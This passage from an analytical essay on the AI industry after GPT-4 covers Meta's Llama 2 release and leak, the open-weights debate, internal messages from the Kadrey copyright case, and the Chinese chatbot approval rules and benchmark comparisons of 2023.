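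Anthropic's behaviour in 2023 can't settle whether it chose to stay behind its competitors. Claude and Claude 2 were mostly weaker than GPT-4, which is consistent with that choice, but also with Anthropic trying as hard as it could with less money and fewer chips. Anthropic did immediately release a 100,000-token context window, an area where it could take the lead.

Defenders of the company also reply that a developer needs competitive models to have any influence on safety. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which a careful company's success forces others to copy its precautions. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so when they published policies similar to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its September 2023 rules for handling more dangerous models. Customers, officials and rivals would take less notice of a company with a mediocre chatbot. Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark,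 told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money".

The reply is a better reason for staying near the front than for taking the lead, since a company doesn't have to overtake everybody to be worth copying. Any developer that thinks it is more careful than the rest can also use it to justify going faster. Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an AI think tank, pointed out to Perrigo that the precautions were voluntary and could give way to the profit motive. Amodei has compared the 2022 decision to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by betraying the other although both would gain from cooperating. Semafor reported that by 2026 he was saying that a slower pace would be safer but that Anthropic could not slow down alone.

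## Meta's open release of Llama 2

On 18 July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Meta released Llama 2, a language model that businesses could download and build into their products for free. It scored close to the model behind the original ChatGPT on some tests but far below GPT-4 on all of them. Meta had started training it before GPT-4 came out, so GPT-4 was not the reason for the project. But three months after Llama 2's release, the executive in charge named GPT-4 as Meta's next target.

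### The first LLaMA and its leak

Meta released the first LLaMA in February in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. It had trained fairly small models on a lot of text so that researchers without much computing power could run and study them. Meta wrote that outsiders could then work on problems such as bias, toxic language and invented facts. Researchers had to apply for a copy, and Meta decided each application separately.

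About a week later, a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the full model, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*. Torrent users download pieces of a file from many other users' computers, so there is no central copy to delete. CyberScoop called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public.

Meta didn't deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. It asked GitHub to take down one user's copy for copyright infringement. That copy went offline, but the torrents kept circulating.

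On 27 February, three days after LLaMA's release and two weeks before GPT-4's, Zuckerberg announced a product group that brought together work on generative AI from across Meta. Axios reported that its head was Ahmad Al-Dahle, a vice-president who had spent 16 years at Apple. Fortune (2023) described the group as part of the rush that followed ChatGPT, which had come out a few weeks after Meta laid off 11,000 people. Meta released Llama 2 under this group's name, not that of its older research laboratory. It had therefore moved its language models from researchers to product developers.

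### The senators' letter

On 6 June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who led the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Zuckerberg about the leak. They called it regrettable but predictable, and said Meta appeared not to have meaningfully assessed the risk beforehand.

The senators compared how ChatGPT and LLaMA responded to a request for a note in which the writer pretends to be someone's son and asks for money. ChatGPT refused, and LLaMA wrote the note. The comparison was somewhat unfair, because OpenAI had fine-tuned ChatGPT to refuse such requests, while LLaMA was a base model with no such training. But the senators' point was that Meta had chosen to distribute LLaMA in that state.

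The senators had little evidence of actual harm. People had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford had withdrawn Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA, after it gave wrong and troubling answers. The senators were more worried about what spammers and fraudsters might do later.

They also complained that Meta had published much less about LLaMA's risks than OpenAI had about GPT-4's. That was true, although Meta had disclosed far more than OpenAI about how it built its model. They asked nine questions, including whether Meta had considered letting researchers use the model on its own servers instead of releasing the weights, and whether it had any rule for deciding that a model was too capable to release. Six weeks later, Meta released Llama 2, a better model, to a much wider public.

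### What Meta released in July

Meta released Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, each as a base model and as a chatbot called Llama 2-Chat. It had also trained a 34-billion-parameter version, but held it back for lack of time to red-team it sufficiently.

Meta (2023) named Microsoft its preferred partner and offered Llama 2 through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services and through the AI company Hugging Face. Microsoft was also a major investor in OpenAI, but it could still gain from Llama 2 by renting computers to customers who wanted to run the free model.

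Touvron, Martin and colleagues, the Meta team that built the model, compared its largest version with OpenAI's models in *Llama 2* (2023).

| Test | Llama 2 (70 billion) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 68.9% | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 56.8% | 57.1% | 92.0% |
| Short programming problems (HumanEval) | 29.9% | 48.1% | 67.0% |

Llama 2 almost matched GPT-3.5 on the first two tests but was much worse at programming. Touvron and colleagues acknowledged a large gap between Llama 2 and GPT-4, and they used GPT-4, as the more capable model, to judge Llama 2's answers against those of other chatbots. On release day, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Llama 2* that this was the first open model to convince him it was on ChatGPT's level, except in coding. He still thought it was well behind GPT-4 and Claude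 2.

The chat versions probably mattered more to businesses than the test scores. Companies and researchers had already published base models about as good as GPT-3, but Touvron and colleagues pointed out that none could replace ChatGPT, Bard or Claude, because those products had also gone through expensive fine-tuning that their developers kept private. Meta spent several months on this stage, paying people to compare pairs of answers and collecting their judgements in weekly batches. It then gave away the chat models and described the method in detail. People who downloaded Llama 2 also didn't have to repeat the training of the base models, which had taken 3.3 million hours of computing on Nvidia chips.

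### Why critics said it was not open source

Meta called Llama 2 open source. Lambert replied that it technically was not, because Meta did not make its use and development fully available to everyone. The licence allowed commercial use, but a company whose product had 700 million or more monthly users, such as Google, needed separate permission.

Llama 2 is more accurately called "open weights" than open source. An open-source licence, as programmers normally define it, lets anyone use the software for any purpose. The user limit and Meta's acceptable use policy, which prohibits certain uses, both break that rule. Meta also withheld the training data and the reward models used in fine-tuning, so outsiders could run and alter Llama 2 but could not rebuild it from scratch or check what it had learned from.

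Meta disclosed less about the training data for Llama 2 than it had for the first LLaMA. It had listed the first model's datasets, including Wikipedia, GitHub and collections of books, but described Llama 2's data only as a new mix of publicly available online data.

Some critics objected to Meta calling Llama 2 open source. The label helped the company because open-source software has a good reputation among programmers and lawmakers, and the senators had praised it in their letter. Most developers lost little in practice, since hardly any had enough users to reach the license's 700 million threshold.

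Meta also made Llama 3 free for commercial use when it released the model in April 2024. In June 2025, a federal judge in a copyright case against Meta wrote that the public could download every Llama model, subject to certain restrictions (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment*, 2025).

### Giving away what rivals sell

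Meta earned its money from advertising on Facebook and Instagram and, unlike OpenAI, did not sell access to a language model. If a start-up were paying OpenAI $100,000 a year to use GPT-3.5 but could run Llama 2 on rented computers for $60,000, OpenAI would have to cut its price, offer something better or lose the customer. Meta would lose no sales in any of these cases.

Zuckerberg described a version of this to investors in April 2023, about six weeks after GPT-4's release. The Stack's *Meta AI investment* reports that he argued most companies training large language models had business models that led them to keep their work closed. If Meta helped to create an open alternative, he expected much of the industry to standardise on the open tools and help improve them. He repeated the argument on the second-quarter earnings call, after Llama 2 came out, and compared the model to PyTorch, a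 free programming framework that Meta had created and that much of the AI industry uses (Meta, 2023). Meta had benefited from other people's improvements to PyTorch.

This strategy seems to have taken shape gradually. In 2023, while Meta still restricted LLaMA to research, the newsletter Stratechery judged that Meta sensed an opportunity in open source but wasn't yet sure how to use it. The leak may have helped persuade the company. Meta received more than 100,000 requests for the first LLaMA, and outside developers were soon building on it.

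Critics doubted that generosity played much part in Meta's releases. The senators noted that Meta's chief AI scientist had called open models key to the company's commercial success, and wrote that Meta was only "purporting" to have released LLaMA for research. Lambert welcomed Llama 2 and called it "a huge blow to the closed-source providers", but he was surprised that Meta talked of democratising AI when power over the technology's development and use is so unequal. The judge in the copyright case concluded that Llama "was ultimately developed for commercial reasons".

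The judge supported that conclusion with Meta's forecast of $460 billion to $1.4 trillion in revenue over ten years. The figure is hard to interpret because the ruling describes it in one passage as revenue from all of Meta's generative AI and in another as revenue from Llama alone. The forecast was also made well after 2023, so it is weak evidence of what Meta's managers expected when they chose to give the model away.

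The public benefits can be real even though Meta had a commercial motive, which Zuckerberg never hid from investors. But that motive suggests the policy might not last if Meta took the lead. A company that is behind loses the least revenue by giving its model away, because few customers would have paid for it anyway. If Meta had built a model better than GPT-4, releasing it for free would have meant giving up real sales, and rivals could have learned from it.

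### The argument over open weights

A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can correct a fault for every user at once, ban an abusive customer or switch the model off. It loses these powers when it releases the model's weights. It can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it and pass it on. It can sue people who break the licence only if it can find them. A user with some technical skill can also fine-tune the model to undo its refusals, since the refusals came from fine-tuning.

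The best argument against the release is that it can't be undone. A developer who discovers six months after launch that a closed model gives dangerous help to criminals can largely stop the harm, but a developer who has released the weights can't, and so has to judge the risk correctly in advance. Blumenthal and Hawley acknowledged that closed models could be abused too, citing people's use of ChatGPT to write malware and fraudulent emails. They objected that an open model, once released, "will always be available to bad actors". They pointed to Stable Diffusion, an open image generator that people had used to make pornographic fakes of real women.

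Meta argued that openness made models safer because thousands of researchers and developers could find problems faster than one company. Some experts on the open side added that if a few large companies control all the best models, outsiders can't study them properly and smaller firms can't compete. The senators repeated this point in their letter. *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I* (Guzman, 2023) reported that some supporters of open research hoped the leak would push developers to build better safeguards.

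The comparison with ordinary software only partly supports Meta. When a volunteer finds a security hole in an open-source program, the maintainers publish a fix, and honest users install it to protect themselves from attackers. With a language model, the attacker is often the user, and has no reason to install a fix that makes the model refuse harmful requests. Outside testing helps developers make their next models safer and helps businesses that want safe chatbots, but it doesn't change the copies that fraudsters already have.

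How much this mattered in 2023 depended on what Llama 2 added to existing tools. ChatGPT had a free version that was at least as capable, so a fraudster using Llama 2 gained privacy and freedom from refusals but not a better assistant. I think the release was therefore defensible, and that the argument against it was mostly about setting a precedent for stronger models. Meta worded its own position cautiously, defending an open approach for "today's AI models".

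Open weights could also affect the race among AI developers. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, more competitors make a disaster more likely. Llama 2 made it easier to compete in selling chatbots, both in the US and in countries such as China, but not to train a model like GPT-4, so it added few competitors capable of challenging the leading labs. It probably affected those labs mainly through price. Once a model close to GPT-3.5 was free, OpenAI had more reason to keep its paid models well ahead, which would tend to speed up releases.

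### Messages from the copyright case

In July 2023 a group of authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, sued Meta for training Llama on their books without permission. The court in *Kadrey v. Meta* later unsealed internal messages that the authors had filed as exhibits, and two of the messages are directly relevant to Meta's motives.

*Court filings show Meta staffers discussed using copyrighted content for AI training* (TechCrunch, 2025) describes a February 2023 chat in which the research engineer Xavier Martinet proposed acquiring books first and letting executives decide, on the principle of asking forgiveness, not permission. Martinet added that this was why Meta had set up its generative AI group, "so we can be less risk averse".

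Meta announced that group on 27 February, so Martinet either wrote the message in the last two days of the month or knew about the group before the announcement. Either way, the message came before GPT-4's release. The risk under discussion was a copyright lawsuit, not a dangerous model, and Martinet was an engineer giving an opinion on a decision executives had made.

A reply from Melanie Kambadur, a senior manager, is better evidence because it describes how approvals had changed in practice. She wrote that the team still needed licences or approval to use public data, but that it now had more money, more lawyers and a faster way to get decisions from above, and that the lawyers were "being a bit less conservative". Both employees co-wrote the Llama 2 paper.

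The later message is an October 2023 email from Al-Dahle, the head of the group, to Hugo Touvron, that paper's first author. According to The Verge's *Inside Meta’s race to beat OpenAI*, Al-Dahle wrote that Meta's goal "needs to be GPT4" and that the company had to learn how to build frontier models "and win this race". This is much stronger evidence of intent than Martinet's remark, since Al-Dahle ran the project and was telling a leading researcher what to aim for. Windows Central's *Meta allegedly used 'crude tactics' to close in on OpenAI’s 2-year lead* and PetaPixel's *Meta Discussed Using Copyrighted Content for AI Training Purposes, Lawsuit Reveals*, among other articles, repeat these reports without adding independent evidence.

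In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, Meta downloaded Library Genesis, a collection of pirated books and papers, to find out whether they would improve its models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Meta planned to license the books if they proved useful, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million. In negotiations, only one publisher named a price, and the necessary rights usually belonged to authors rather than publishers. In spring 2023, after employees had taken the question to Zuckerberg, Meta decided to use the pirated copies and then stopped trying to buy licences.

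In an undated email, Sony Theakanath, a director of product management, called the collection essential for matching the best models' scores and wrote that OpenAI and the French start-up Mistral were using it too, citing "word of mouth". Askell and colleagues had warned that companies may cut corners because they expect others to, and a rumour was apparently enough to create that expectation at Meta. Neither OpenAI nor Mistral has said whether it used the collection.

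The same email set conditions on the approval for Llama 3. Employees were to remove books clearly marked as stolen and test the model for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Meta would not disclose that it had used the collection. Meta took a bigger legal risk but still asked for at least one serious safety test, so "less risk averse" does not prove that it became careless about everything. The secrecy is harder to defend, particularly from a company promoting its openness. Meta had also asked GitHub to remove LLaMA for copyright infringement only weeks before deciding to train on pirated books.

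The messages are useful evidence because employees wrote them at the time and for each other. But the authors' lawyers chose which ones to file, and reporters then selected from those. A full record might include messages from managers who urged caution.

In June 2025 the judge ruled for Meta on the authors' main claim, that training on their books broke copyright law. He stressed that these thirteen authors had made the wrong arguments, and that such training would be illegal in many circumstances. A separate claim, that Meta had shared pirated books while downloading them, remained open. In July 2026 he told the authors to wait before appealing, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023), a running record of the case.

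### Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4

Meta trained Llama 2 between January and July 2023, according to its model card. Training therefore began at least six weeks before GPT-4's release, and before the first LLaMA was public. Llama 2 may have been an early response to the competition, or simply the next version of a research project that was going well.

Meta could still have changed its plans for Llama 2 after the January date. The 70-billion-parameter model took about 1.7 million chip-hours to train, or roughly 36 days on 2,000 chips, so Meta could have started or restarted the run after seeing GPT-4's scores, though there is no sign that it did. Touvron and colleagues described Llama 2 as an updated LLaMA with more data and a longer context window, which is what one would expect without GPT-4.

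GPT-4 more plausibly influenced the licence. Meta barred commercial use of LLaMA in February and allowed it for Llama 2 in July, and Zuckerberg was talking to investors about an open ecosystem by late April. The policy probably changed after GPT-4's release on 14 March. But the leak of LLaMA and the demand for it came in the same months, and either could explain the change. ChatGPT was also among the products Meta wanted to undercut, and that would have been reason enough on its own. No published message connects the licence to GPT-4.

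Llama 3 was clearly a response to GPT-4. Al-Dahle named GPT-4 as the target in an email to Touvron about three months after Llama 2's release, so he must have been writing about the next model. The email explains how good Meta wanted that model to be, but not why Meta was building chatbots. One executive had told colleagues that only a shortage of data kept Meta from being as good as ChatGPT, according to a New York Times report summarised by The Verge. Even with GPT-4 as a target, Meta did not release Llama 3 until thirteen months after GPT-4 came out.

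## Chinese chatbots and the government approval rule

Baidu launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Baidu had set the date before GPT-4 came out, so Ernie Bot, like Bard and Claude, was an early response. From that summer on, Chinese developers needed government approval to open a chatbot to the public, while American companies decided for themselves when theirs were ready.

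### Baidu's race to 16 March

In December 2022 Robin Li, Baidu's co-founder and chief executive, cited ChatGPT in an internal talk as an example of where the company could take the lead, according to *Bloomberg*, 爱集微's summary of a Bloomberg report. By 30 January 2023 Baidu was planning to launch a chatbot in March. A person familiar with the project told Reuters that the chatbot would start as a separate app and gradually become part of Baidu's search engine (*China's Baidu to launch ChatGPT-style bot in March*). Baidu confirmed the project on 7 February, five weeks before GPT-4's release, and its shares rose 13% (Fan, 2023, *Baidu announces internal testing of 'Ernie Bot' to complete soon*).

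Ten days later, Baidu's chief technology officer, Wang Haifeng, was in charge of the project, and employees said management wanted it released within a month. *Baidu Names CTO Wang Haifeng as Head of Ernie Bot Project* (Liao, 2023) cites the Chinese news site 36Kr for both details.

About a week before the launch, hundreds of people at Baidu were working around the clock, and other teams had lent staff and computer chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report extracted in Slashdot's *Baidu Scrambles To Ready China's First ChatGPT Equivalent Ahead of Launch*. Baidu was still training the underlying model, and the chatbot struggled with some basic functions. Some employees told the newspaper they had not had enough time to build a product that worked well, according to ETCentric's *Baidu Rushes Ernie Launch to Meet China’s Chatbot Demand*.

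The newspaper's report gave 16 March as the launch date, so Baidu can't have chosen it because of GPT-4. The report also described the launch as a calculated gamble to get ahead of Chinese rivals with similar plans. Baidu was therefore hurrying because of ChatGPT's success and competition at home.

### The launch and the cancelled livestream

Li presented Ernie Bot in Beijing with slides and recorded videos, without a live demonstration. They showed it answering questions about the science-fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem*, naming a company, writing a business newsletter and composing a poem. *Investors didn’t think much of Baidu’s ChatGPT-competitor debut* (Taylor, 2023) quotes one fund manager's complaint that "it's all just PowerPoints". Baidu's Hong Kong shares fell by as much as 10% and closed 6.4% lower, which took about $3 billion off the company's value.

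Li admitted that the chatbot was not perfect and said Baidu needed to launch it that day "because the market demands it." A statement from the chief executive is better evidence of commercial pressure than his staff's anonymous complaints, but it is not evidence of pressure from GPT-4, since there had been demand for a Chinese chatbot for months.

Only people with an invitation code could try Ernie Bot. *Baidu's Share Price Tumbles As It Unveils AI-powered Ernie Bot* (Zou, 2023) reported that Baidu did not disclose the size of its model, and that Li acknowledged it was weaker in English than in Chinese, partly because it had been trained on too little English text. Li said that 650 companies had signed up to use the chatbot, The Standard (2023) reported, and Baidu's shares, which had fallen at the unveiling, recovered the next day.

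Baidu had planned a second launch on 27 March, for a business version, with a livestream for the press and public. It replaced the event with a closed meeting for the first companies testing the product and sent reporters more recorded videos. Baidu said it wanted to give priority to the more than 120,000 companies that had applied for a trial. Its shares fell by as much as 4.5% that morning. Baptista also reported, in *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*, that Reuters had tested the ordinary version and found that it had a good command of Chinese but made factual errors and avoided political questions.

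The demand was probably real, but it doesn't fully explain the cancellation, because a company can show a product to the public and serve its customers in the same week. Recorded videos also protected Baidu from the kind of public mistake that had hurt Google in February, and Baidu may not have trusted the chatbot in front of an audience.

### A market without ChatGPT

OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in China, and DW's *China* describes the chatbot as banned there. People could reach it through a virtual private network, which disguises a user's location, or through resellers who charged for each question. Jiang's *Baidu, SenseTime open AI chatbots to the public* reports that some users were still content with these workarounds in late August, but a bank or an online shop could hardly build a service on them.

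Unlike an American start-up, which had to give people a reason to leave ChatGPT, a Chinese company could succeed with a worse chatbot if it was legal, easy to access and good at Chinese. An analyst quoted by Taylor called Baidu the best "national champion" in a "semi-segregated" AI market. OpenAI had predicted that GPT-4 would increase demand for competing products abroad, but GPT-4 may not have caused the 120,000 applications to Baidu, which came less than two weeks after its release and followed months of publicity about ChatGPT. GPT-4 took few customers directly from Chinese companies, so they were a greater threat to one another.

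Other launches followed quickly. Tsinghua University's ChatGLM came out in the same week as GPT-4 and Ernie Bot, with a small version, ChatGLM-6B, that anyone could download. SenseTime, a company known for image recognition, presented its SenseNova models in April, according to KrASIA's *China's Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage*. In July, outside researchers tested version 1.5 of Spark, a chatbot from the speech-recognition company iFlytek. Alibaba was working on a chatbot for its office software before Ernie Bot came out, and by the end of August it was seeking approval to open one, Tongyi Qianwen, to the public. Tencent used its Hunyuan model in advertising, and in September one of its senior executives spoke of a "war of a hundred models" (The Japan Times, 2023).

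Caixin's *Year in Review* (2023) reported that the consultancy CCID had counted about 130 language models launched by Chinese companies, universities and institutes between 2019 and July 2023. Of these, 64 were launched in 2023, or about nine a month, compared with one or two a month over the previous four years. The brokerage CLSA also counted at least 130, or 40% of the world's total. Counts that leave out small models are lower. *China making headway in large-scale AI models* (Cheng, 2023) reported that a research institute had found at least 79 models with more than a billion parameters by late May.

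About half of the 130 models were older than the boom, and many of the companies that hurried in 2023 already had earlier work to build on. The monthly rate jumped sharply, but CCID's figures start in January, so they do not separate GPT-4's effect from the effect ChatGPT was already having.

### From the April draft to the August approvals

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. It issued the final version with six other government bodies on 13 July, and the rules took effect on 15 August. *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* (Zou and Zhang, 2025) calls them the world's first legally binding rules aimed specifically at generative AI.

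The Chinese central government softened the rules considerably between April and July. The table compares its *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) with its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

| Subject | Draft, April | Final rules, July |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of AI products, as well as public services | Public services only |
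| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective steps to make output more accurate |
| Forbidden output | Filter it, and retrain the model within three months | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Security assessment | Submit to the national regulator before launch | Carry out under "relevant state provisions", if the service can sway public opinion |
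| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan for serious cases | No amount given; penalties under existing laws, or suspension |

No developer could have met the draft's demand for accuracy, because every language model of the time produced false statements. Zou and Zhang attribute the final rule's narrower scope and lighter duties to feedback during the consultation. They also note a growing emphasis on developing the industry, and quote a prominent Chinese legal scholar who considered falling behind in technology the greatest danger.

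A company that wanted to open a chatbot to the public had to register its algorithm with the authorities and pass a security assessment. The assessment was much harder than the older one internet companies already knew, for which they filled in forms on a government website and usually had an answer within a month. Developers of large models had to send the national regulator a report that normally ran to more than a hundred pages, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part III)*, which called the assessment the toughest hurdle on the way to market.

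The firm could not find a clear legal basis for it. The draft had required companies to apply to the national regulator, but the final rules referred only to state provisions, without specifying which. A company reading them might have concluded that the older form was enough, but in practice it was not.

The government did not publish detailed criteria in time for the first applicants. TC260, a national standards committee, released a draft standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, in October 2023, and the final version followed in February 2024. The standard covers training data, the model and the provider's safety measures.

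The regulator approved the first eight models on 31 August 2023. They included models from Baidu, SenseTime, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and the start-ups Zhipu AI, MiniMax and Baichuan. Yicai reported that people could register for four of the chatbots that day, while Alibaba and iFlytek were still waiting for approval. Alibaba and Tencent had approval by the end of October, according to Caixin's *In Depth* (2023).

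### Whether approval slowed the chatbots down

Ernie Bot opened to the public 168 days after its launch. The approval rule did not cause all of that delay. Baidu restricted access in March, before even the draft rules existed, and Google also began with a waitlist for Bard. Ernie Bot still made basic mistakes and ran on chips borrowed from other teams, so it would probably have needed some weeks of limited access without the rule.

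The rule does explain the end of the wait. Several companies opened their chatbots on the same day, which is unlikely to have been chance, so at least some of these products had been ready earlier. *Large language model development in China thrives, but geopolitics may spell trouble*, a commentary from MERICS, a German think tank on China, also attributes the country's late start to heavy regulation. But the length of the delay varied widely. ByteDance began testing its chatbot, Doubao, with outside users only on 17 August, according to KrASIA's *Baidu’s Ernie Bot among eight Chinese LLM products approved for public launch*, and had approval two weeks later.

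The effect on Baidu's testing window was larger. The company was still training the model about a week before the launch, so it had at most a few days to test the finished version before the first invited users got it. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about seven months. The wait until August gave Baidu more than five months to watch a limited group of users and correct faults before letting in everyone else. However, Baidu spent part of that time on new versions. It announced a better one in June, so the model it released to the public in August had probably been tested for about two months.

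The approval rule also gave Chinese companies less reason to fear that a competitor would gain by cutting corners, since no domestic rival could legally skip the assessment to launch a public chatbot first. Foreign companies could not do so either, because the final rules required the authorities to take technical measures against noncompliant foreign services. Companies still had reason to race for a place in the first batch of approvals, but a rushed assessment report would not have helped them get one.

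The rule slowed public access much more than it slowed development. It did not cover models that a company built, studied or used without offering them to the public, and Baidu was already running trials with business customers in March. Chinese developers kept releasing new models while the government was writing the rules. In OpenAI's terms, the approval rule reduced one part of acceleration risk, the pressure to lower standards before a public release, but did little to slow AI development.

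### The harms that mattered for approval

The first requirement in the final rules is adherence to "Core Socialist Values". The rules forbid content that incites people to overturn the socialist system, harms the nation's image, undermines national unity or promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred. They also forbid violent or obscene content and false information. Developers must also take measures against discrimination and respect privacy and intellectual property.

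Some of these restrictions cover risks that OpenAI had examined in GPT-4, such as disinformation and bias, while others serve censorship. Ernie Bot was already avoiding political questions in March, before the draft appeared, so Baidu evidently knew what the authorities would object to without the new rules. The rules do not mention help with making weapons, and the final version dropped the draft's reference to users who write malicious software, leaving only a general duty to act against illegal activities.

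A company preparing for this assessment had more reason to test its chatbot for forbidden topics than for dangerous abilities. In *Baidu reveals expectations-beating earnings and touts its new ChatGPT-like AI models* (Lim, 2023), Paul Triolo, an adviser on Chinese technology policy, said that Chinese developers gave little priority to the debate over existential risk from AI, and that the government would lead any discussion of it.

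Even so, the approved chatbots were not always worse than American ones at refusing ordinary harmful requests. *中文语境下的人工智能大语言模型评测* (蒋, 李 and 苗, 2024), published in January 2024 by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, tested 14 models in Chinese. The test included more than 200 requests involving harms such as crime, invasions of privacy and physical injury, some worded to trick a model out of its safeguards. Human raters scored each answer on whether the model recognised the danger and gave responsible advice. Baidu's Ernie 4.0 came first, with 68.25 out of 100, and GPT-4 came tenth, with 59.00.

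MiniMax's model did worst of all 14 on the trick requests, scoring 40.92, although the regulator had approved a MiniMax model in the first batch. The researchers used the developer interface, which may lack some of the public app's filters. Still, the result suggests that a company could pass the assessment without making its model hard to manipulate.

### Claims to match GPT-4

At Ernie Bot's launch in March, Li said that it was close to ChatGPT "or even ChatGPT-4" and that Google and Facebook had nothing at the same level. In June Baidu claimed that its latest version beat GPT-3.5 overall and GPT-4 in Chinese, according to the South China Morning Post's *Baidu says latest version of Ernie Bot has surpassed ChatGPT 3.5*. On 17 October Li presented Ernie 4.0, this time with a live demonstration, and said that it matched GPT-4's general capabilities (Fortune, 2023).

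The first independent tests contradicted the March claim. In the summer of 2023, *SuperCLUE* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2023) put 600 open-ended questions in Chinese to 11 models. GPT-4 compared each model's answer with ChatGPT's and chose the better one or declared a tie. GPT-4's own answers won or tied 94.64% of the time. Ernie Bot's won or tied 50.48% of the time and lost the rest. The best Chinese model, from MiniMax, won or tied 57.94% of the time.

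Using GPT-4 to judge its own answers is an obvious weakness, though Xu and colleagues found that human raters largely agreed with its judgments. On the multiple-choice questions, which needed no judge, GPT-4 scored 70.67% and Ernie Bot 56.67%. Xu and colleagues concluded that Chinese models were far behind the best in the world. *AlignBench* (2023), another test in Chinese, gave one of the ChatGLM models 6.24, just above GPT-3.5 at 6.08 and well below GPT-4 at 7.53.

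Ernie 4.0 was much better, and Baidu's October claim has some support. These are its results in the Hong Kong test, which weighted each area based on the opinions of nine specialists.

| Area | Weight | Ernie 4.0 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| General language | 40.56% | 80.03 | 80.60 | 82.59 |
| School and university subjects | 32.22% | 73.07 | 65.79 | 67.82 |
| Safety and responsibility | 27.22% | 68.25 | 59.00 | 67.25 |
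| Overall | | 74.58 | 69.95 | 73.66 |

Ernie 4.0 led GPT-4 by 4.6 points overall. A little over half of that lead came from the safety questions and the rest from the exams, many of which were recent Chinese school papers. GPT-4 was very slightly ahead on general language. Only Ernie 4.0 and Alibaba's model could write verse to the strict patterns of Song-dynasty lyrics.

The evidence on reasoning is less favourable to Baidu. In the Hong Kong test, Ernie 4.0 got 80% of the reasoning questions right and GPT-4 got 76.25%, but with only 80 questions, that is a difference of three answers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which had an approved model of its own, ran a broader evaluation that month. *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning* (Liu, 2024) reports that the evaluation placed Ernie 4.0 just below GPT-4 Turbo but found that Chinese models still needed much improvement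 in complex reasoning. One of the laboratory's scientists said that nonsense does little harm in casual chat but makes a model useless for analysing a company's accounts.

Later results also depended on the subject. In SuperCLUE's April 2024 round, GPT-4 Turbo scored more than four points above Ernie 4.0, even in Chinese, according to ChinAI's *One Year of Ranking Chinese Large Language Models* (2024). Le reported that in a Tsinghua University test, foreign models were ahead in most abilities but Chinese models were better at tasks involving the Chinese language. *CS-Bench* (2024) found that Ernie 4.0 outperformed GPT-4 on computer science questions in Chinese.

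Li's October claim was therefore roughly right for everyday use in Chinese but too generous for difficult reasoning, and none of these tests supports it for English. ABC17 News' *Baidu says its AI is in the same league as GPT-4* noted that Baidu initially opened Ernie 4.0 only to invited users, so outsiders could not check the claim right away. The comparison was out of date within weeks because OpenAI had released GPT-4 Turbo by early November.

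The claims are also evidence about motives. Baidu started Ernie Bot because of ChatGPT, but it publicly compared itself with GPT-4 from the week that model was released. Ernie 4.0, released seven months later, is the Chinese product most likely to have been a response to GPT-4. No published internal document confirms this, whereas Al-Dahle's email does so for Meta. The public comparisons don't confirm it either, because a company would choose the best-known model for comparison whatever its engineers were aiming at.

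### American chips and Meta's models

In March, Baidu's teams lent the Ernie Bot project chips of a kind that Chinese companies could no longer buy because of American sanctions. In November, Li said that Baidu had stockpiled enough chips for the near term but that the restrictions could force Chinese developers to merge their efforts. Alibaba had just shelved plans to make its cloud business independent, citing uncertainty over the same rules, as Lim reported.

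The shortage made the large number of Chinese models look wasteful, because dozens of developers were dividing scarce chips, much as Google's two laboratories had before their merger. Li later said the war of a hundred models had wasted a huge amount of computing power, according to the China Media Project. He had an interest in fewer competitors, but his criticism was sound, because dividing a limited supply of chips among so many developers left each with less computing power.

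Some developers needed fewer chips because they built on Meta's models instead of training their own. Ziya-13B, from a Chinese research institute, was a version of the first LLaMA, whose licence barred commercial use. Baidu's cloud division offered a version of Llama 2 with improved Chinese. These models were cheap to make but not very good. Ziya-13B won or tied against ChatGPT on only 22% of the SuperCLUE questions, and Baidu's version of Llama 2 came twelfth of 14 in the Hong Kong test, while its own Ernie 4.0 came first. In 2023 the leading Chinese companies depended far more on American chips than on Llama.

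By late 2026 the dependence on open models had largely reversed. The best open-weight models were Chinese, though still some months behind the strongest closed American models. The number of Chinese models had also grown, reaching 1,509 by July 2025, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025). That was 40% of the world's total, the same share CLSA had estimated in 2023. In November 2026 Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, kept its weights private and claimed that it rivalled the models of OpenAI and Anthropic.

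## Release dates: did models come out faster after GPT-4?

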